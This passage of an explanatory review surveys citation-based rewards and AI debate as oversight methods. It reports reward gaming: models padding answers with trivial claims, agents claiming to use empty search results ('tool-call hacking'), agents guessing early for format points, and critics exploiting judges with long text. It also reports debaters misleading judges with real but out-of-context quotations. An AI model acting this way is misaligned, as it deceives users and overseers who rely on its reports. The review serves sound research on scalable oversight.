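Human ratings are slow to collect, so later researchers automated the check. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It uses an entailment model, which predicts whether a passage implies a statement, to calculate each answer's citation recall and precision, usually treating each sentence as one claim.

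The automatic labels matched human labels in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. The entailment model cannot detect partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes another error, in which the check treats a reasonable citation as redundant because another citation already supports the whole sentence.

Selecting answers by an automatic score can exaggerate the improvement. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic score for recall. On factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6. On requests for explanations, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

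Citation scores also reward copying. A system that returns the top search result and cites it gets an almost perfect score, even if it leaves out much of what the user asked for. ALCE therefore measures correctness and fluency as well.

### Scoring two answers

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned these measures into a reward for Llama 2 7B. Each question comes with a list of key facts that a complete answer should include. The total reward is

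0.2 × [(facts included − facts missing) + (supported sentences − unsupported sentences) + (useful citations − useless citations)]

Suppose the question is who proclaimed the People's Republic of China, where and when. The key facts are Mao Zedong, Beijing and 1949. A correct answer gives all three in two sentences, each with one supporting citation. A wrong answer uses the same two sentences but changes the year to 1947 and cites two sources for each sentence. One source for the first sentence supports it, and the other is irrelevant. Both sources for the second sentence give the year as 1949, so neither citation counts as useful.

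| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Sentences | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Citations | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Reward | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |

The wrong answer has twice as many citations but scores much lower. But a model can exploit the formula by adding trivial claims. For example, "Beijing is the capital of China", with one supporting citation, adds 0.4 points, so four such sentences would give the wrong answer the same score as the correct one.

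Llama 2 does not seem to have learned to pad its answers. After training, its answers to a separate set of expert questions contained 14% fewer sentences in total. The researchers had also capped the number of sentences when generating training examples, which would have made padding harder.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that scored well on only some parts of the reward, to see what each part contributes. The table shows the results for one set of factual questions.

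| Reward | Key facts included | Sentences supported | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 40.2% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Correctness only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 75.7% |

Rewarding only correctness left far more sentences without support. Rewarding only citations did little harm here, but it lowered the score for finding correct items from 17.5% to 12.6% on questions that ask for a list. The same entailment model supplied the citation rewards and measured the results, so people might find smaller improvements, as they did with ALCE.

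On the expert questions, the full training method raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of factual claims hardly changed (83.5% before and 83.8% after). The extra support could still help a reader check the answer.

### Weak sources and missing context

Checking whether a source supports a claim does not test whether the source is reliable, and GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues point out that a list of approved sources would not fully solve this, because even good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject.

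In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) restricted the source to Wikipedia, training models to prefer answers that shared more text with it. They compared only answers of similar length so that the training would not favour long ones. For Llama 2 7B, the share of 25-character strings that also appeared in Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. But an answer can share text with Wikipedia and still make a claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. For example, a phrase copied from Wikipedia about a basketball player's record earns the same credit if the model puts the wrong player's name in front of it.

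Quotations can also mislead by omission. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation, as the raters did, so it could not penalise an answer whose quotation left out a sentence that changed the meaning. A model could also cite one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues suggest having another model search for evidence against the claim, as in a debate.

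### Did the agent use what it cites?

A citation can be accurate even if the model ignored the source when forming its answer. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in research agents, which they call tool-call hacking. An agent rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting may learn to run searches without relying on the results.

To show this, they replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". An agent trained in the usual way wrote that it had found the information and carried on. An agent trained with their method, Proof-of-Use, noted that the result was unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers report that they saw the same difference consistently across questions, but they show only one example and don't report how often each agent behaved this way.

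Under Proof-of-Use, the agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it found useful. One part of the reward checks that these citations point to real search results. Another tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the evidence:

- If the agent called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited text with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls.
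- If the agent called them unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far the probability rises.

The agent's reward is the amount the probability moves in the expected direction. If the probability of "helpful" falls from 90% to 20% after the swap, the reward is 0.7 points. If it falls only to 85%, the reward is 0.05.

The final part of the reward is for the answer. Early in training, it depends mainly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and as the agent improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct. Without the reward for support, training became unstable and often collapsed.

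Compared with an agent that had the same tools but the usual rewards, the full method raised accuracy from 61.7% to 67.2% on one set of questions used in training and from 67.4% to 78.0% on another, as scored by an AI judge. It also did better on five sets of questions outside the training data.

However, the swap tests the agent's verdict on the evidence rather than its final answer, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, which means this part of the reward trains the agent to respond to evidence but not to question it.

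### Paying for citations only when the answer is right

Many rewards for research agents add up several scores. Some use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. In *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, an AI judge gives each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines a rubric with three other scores:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

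If each score runs from 0 to 1, a report that fails every criterion in the rubric could still earn up to half the maximum reward. Agents trained this way don't necessarily write such reports, but training can favor an easy part of the reward over a harder one.

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese. When they added a small reward for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right, the format score rose steadily but correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space, because doing so earned the format reward.

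Guessing early can earn more reward than a long search, even when the search is four times as likely to find the right answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.8 points and proper formatting adds 0.2. An early guess is always well formatted but is right only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.24 points on average. A long search finds the right answer 20% of the time and otherwise runs out of space and earns nothing, so it averages 0.20 points.

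Lin and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. In the example, guessing would then earn 0.05 and searching 0.20. With this reward, correctness and formatting improved together in their training run. However, they compared training curves for only one model, and the reward concerned format, not citations.

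Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to citations in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained agents on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the director of a prize-winning film was born. An AI model splits each question into separate facts. To earn credit for a fact, the agent must name the people or things involved, cite pages that support the fact, and connect it to the final answer through other supported facts. Without the last condition, an agent could earn credit for facts about a different film that won the same prize.

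The reward is

0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × s

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and s is the share of facts that earned credit, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at that question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent cannot gain by citing a huge number of them.

The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, and on its Chinese counterpart.

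| Reward | BrowseComp | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| Citation bonus for correct answers | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| Same bonus, without requiring connected facts | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| Citation bonus for all answers | 13.3% | 14.0% |

Giving the bonus to wrong answers as well made the model less accurate than giving no bonus. The training method reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same question, so when few attempts are correct, it can reinforce wrong answers that have good citations.

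In *Proof-of-Use*, rewarding support before correctness made training more stable. This does not necessarily conflict with the result above, because *Proof-of-Use* gradually reduces the reward for support as the agent improves, and the two studies used different models and questions. Neither result shows that one rule is best for all agents.

Rewards that depend on correctness also need questions with known answers, and many requests for research reports have no known answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that their training carried over to such requests to some extent. An AI judge scored the 30-billion-parameter model's reports at 42.0 out of 100, compared with 39.3 after training on correctness alone. But the judge assessed comprehensiveness, insight, readability and adherence to instructions, not whether the citations supported the claims.

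## Do verified quotations help a judge reach the truth in a debate?

Verified quotations seem to help a judge who cannot read the source, probably because they make it harder for a debater to invent evidence. But a real quotation can still support a wrong answer, and a judge who hears only one side may never learn what the quotation leaves out.

### The setting and the quotation check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The method works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

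In many experiments, the debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. The questions come from QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues also used in their study of misleading models. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters mark their quotations with tags. Software checks whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. Unlike GopherCite's software, which blocks invented quotations, this check only labels them.

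### A real quotation for a wrong answer

Suppose the question is when the People's Republic of China was founded, and only the debaters can read a memoir with this passage: "My uncle always swore that Mao proclaimed the People's Republic in 1947. He was two years too early."

The debater arguing for 1947 quotes "Mao proclaimed the People's Republic in 1947". The software verifies the quotation because the memoir contains those words in that order. The debater arguing for 1949 then quotes both sentences in full, and the software verifies them too. The judge can see that the first quotation came from a sentence about the uncle's mistake. If the judge heard only the first debater, the judge would have to suspect that something was missing and ask for it.

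Restoring the context is harder when no single sentence answers the question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater quotes a woman's plan to have many children to argue that the family are missionaries. The other quotes the grandfather's boast about making a hundred million dollars to argue that they are travelling for money. Both quotations are real, but neither gives the reason for the journey. Each debater accuses the other of misinterpretation, so the judge has to decide which reading is more plausible.

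### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Unlike the judges in most later experiments, they could look at the story and click on a quotation to see it in context.

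The table shows how often they chose correctly. The rows separate the questions by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It often fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

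Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though the researchers conclude only that arguments had no clear effect.

The quotations also worked as a surface cue. When workers saw arguments, they were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each additional quotation in the argument supporting it, and 1.2 points more likely for every ten additional words. The correct arguments were not significantly longer than the incorrect ones, so length did not indicate which answer was correct.

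These writers worked independently and could not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments with their own quotations and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, not a significant difference. The judges could also consult the story, so the result may not apply to judges who depend entirely on the debaters.

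### Expert debaters against a single adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only arguments and short verified quotations from a story they could not read. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

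The debates succeeded even though they showed the judge less of the story than consultancies did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. An adviser can quote a lot of the story but leave out the passage that matters. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

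When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% accuracy, compared with 80%). GPT-4 gave less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did. It also argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser was dishonest, which left less for an opponent to add.

### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters, mainly using GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so longer transcripts could not explain an advantage for debate. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

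| Judge (without access to the story) | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also ranked 20 versions of the debaters by how often they persuaded an AI judge. In debates between two copies of the same debater, the judge was more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Selecting persuasive arguments helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer, and advisers more when they defended the wrong one.

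More persuasive debaters also tended to use more and longer verified quotations, so the ranking can't show whether the judge benefited from better arguments or better evidence.

### Weaker judges on other tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. Most of the judges were weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time.

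When debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, debate led to more correct answers than the judge reached alone, but not more than a judge who could read the article. On mathematics, logic and other tasks without a hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over a direct answer. Much of debate's success on reading tasks may therefore come from giving the judge information that the experiment had withheld.

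The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot works. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often than with a single adviser, and accepted correct ones slightly less often.

### Contested factual claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) moved from fiction to claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o debaters and advisers both received relevant sources to cite. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

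| Judges' prior views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges' final answers were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy overall and among people with mainstream views, but not among sceptics. Advisers could still mislead judges despite the citations. When an adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept it only 49.3% of the time. Since both debaters and advisers could cite sources, the experiment doesn't show how much the citations helped.

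An opposing argument can help people even when there is no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after consultancy. Initial accuracy was low partly because about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic. The final figure is also imprecise, since the percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing between two options.

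AI judges did not benefit consistently in this study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Training models to debate

Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates about stories that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points after this training, but it did not improve when a single adviser was trained to be more convincing.

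In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The model both wrote solutions and criticised them, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. There was no hidden text to quote. Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

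However, debate gave the critic a new way to exploit length as a surface cue. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake. The researchers think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

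### Separating quotations from arguments

In the most direct test of what quotations contribute, Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. A GPT-4 Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The same was true when a single adviser replaced the debaters. Adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations therefore helped the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for people to read.

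Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who were slightly more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

The comparison removed both the quotations and the check, so it doesn't show how much the check alone adds. A label can help only if the judge pays attention to it, and AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Similarly, invented references changed some judges' verdicts in earlier tests of authority bias.

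Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of rebuttal from the effect of hearing both sides. In "double consultancy", two advisers argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single adviser, so most of debate's benefit in that experiment came from seeing the case for each answer, quotations included, rather than from rebuttal. Rebuttal might matter more with better debaters, since human judges rated GPT-4 as much worse than people at engaging with an opponent's argument.

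*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, using programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On a programming problem, the critic could give an input that made the program fail. Such an input is like a verified quotation because the judge can test it without trusting the critic.

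### What exact matching cannot detect

An exact match shows only that the words appear in the text. A character's lie would pass the check, and so would a sarcastic remark quoted as if it were sincere.

Ignoring punctuation can also let misquotations pass. If a character asks "The captain killed him?", a debater can quote it as the statement "The captain killed him." If the software deletes punctuation without leaving a space, "15 million" would match "1.5 million". A phrase of two or three common words could match almost any story. An honest quotation with one mistyped word, however, would fail.

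A quotation also can't prove that something is absent. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, one writer argued that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The opposing writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is a strong point that no quotation can prove.

The check also doesn't show whether a debater has chosen the best evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations from the story.

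### Questions with no agreed source text

In the reading experiments, the story determines which answer is right. Both debaters have the full text, which is short enough for them to search thoroughly. Because the story is fiction, the judge's own knowledge helps little, and no other source can contradict it.

Few questions people ask a chatbot are like this. If two debaters disagreed about when the People's Republic of China was founded, one could quote a blog that gives 1947 and the other an encyclopedia that gives 1949. Both quotations would match their sources exactly, and restoring the context would not help, because the blog does make the false claim. The judge would have to decide which source to trust. The opponent might also fail to find a correction published elsewhere.

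Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They leave open whether the approach would work for a scientific question that requires evidence from a large body of published research. They also point out that some of what a model has learned may be hard for it to cite.

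When they tried debate without a hidden text, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge, it was less accurate than ordinary prompting on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions on which GopherCite also did poorly.
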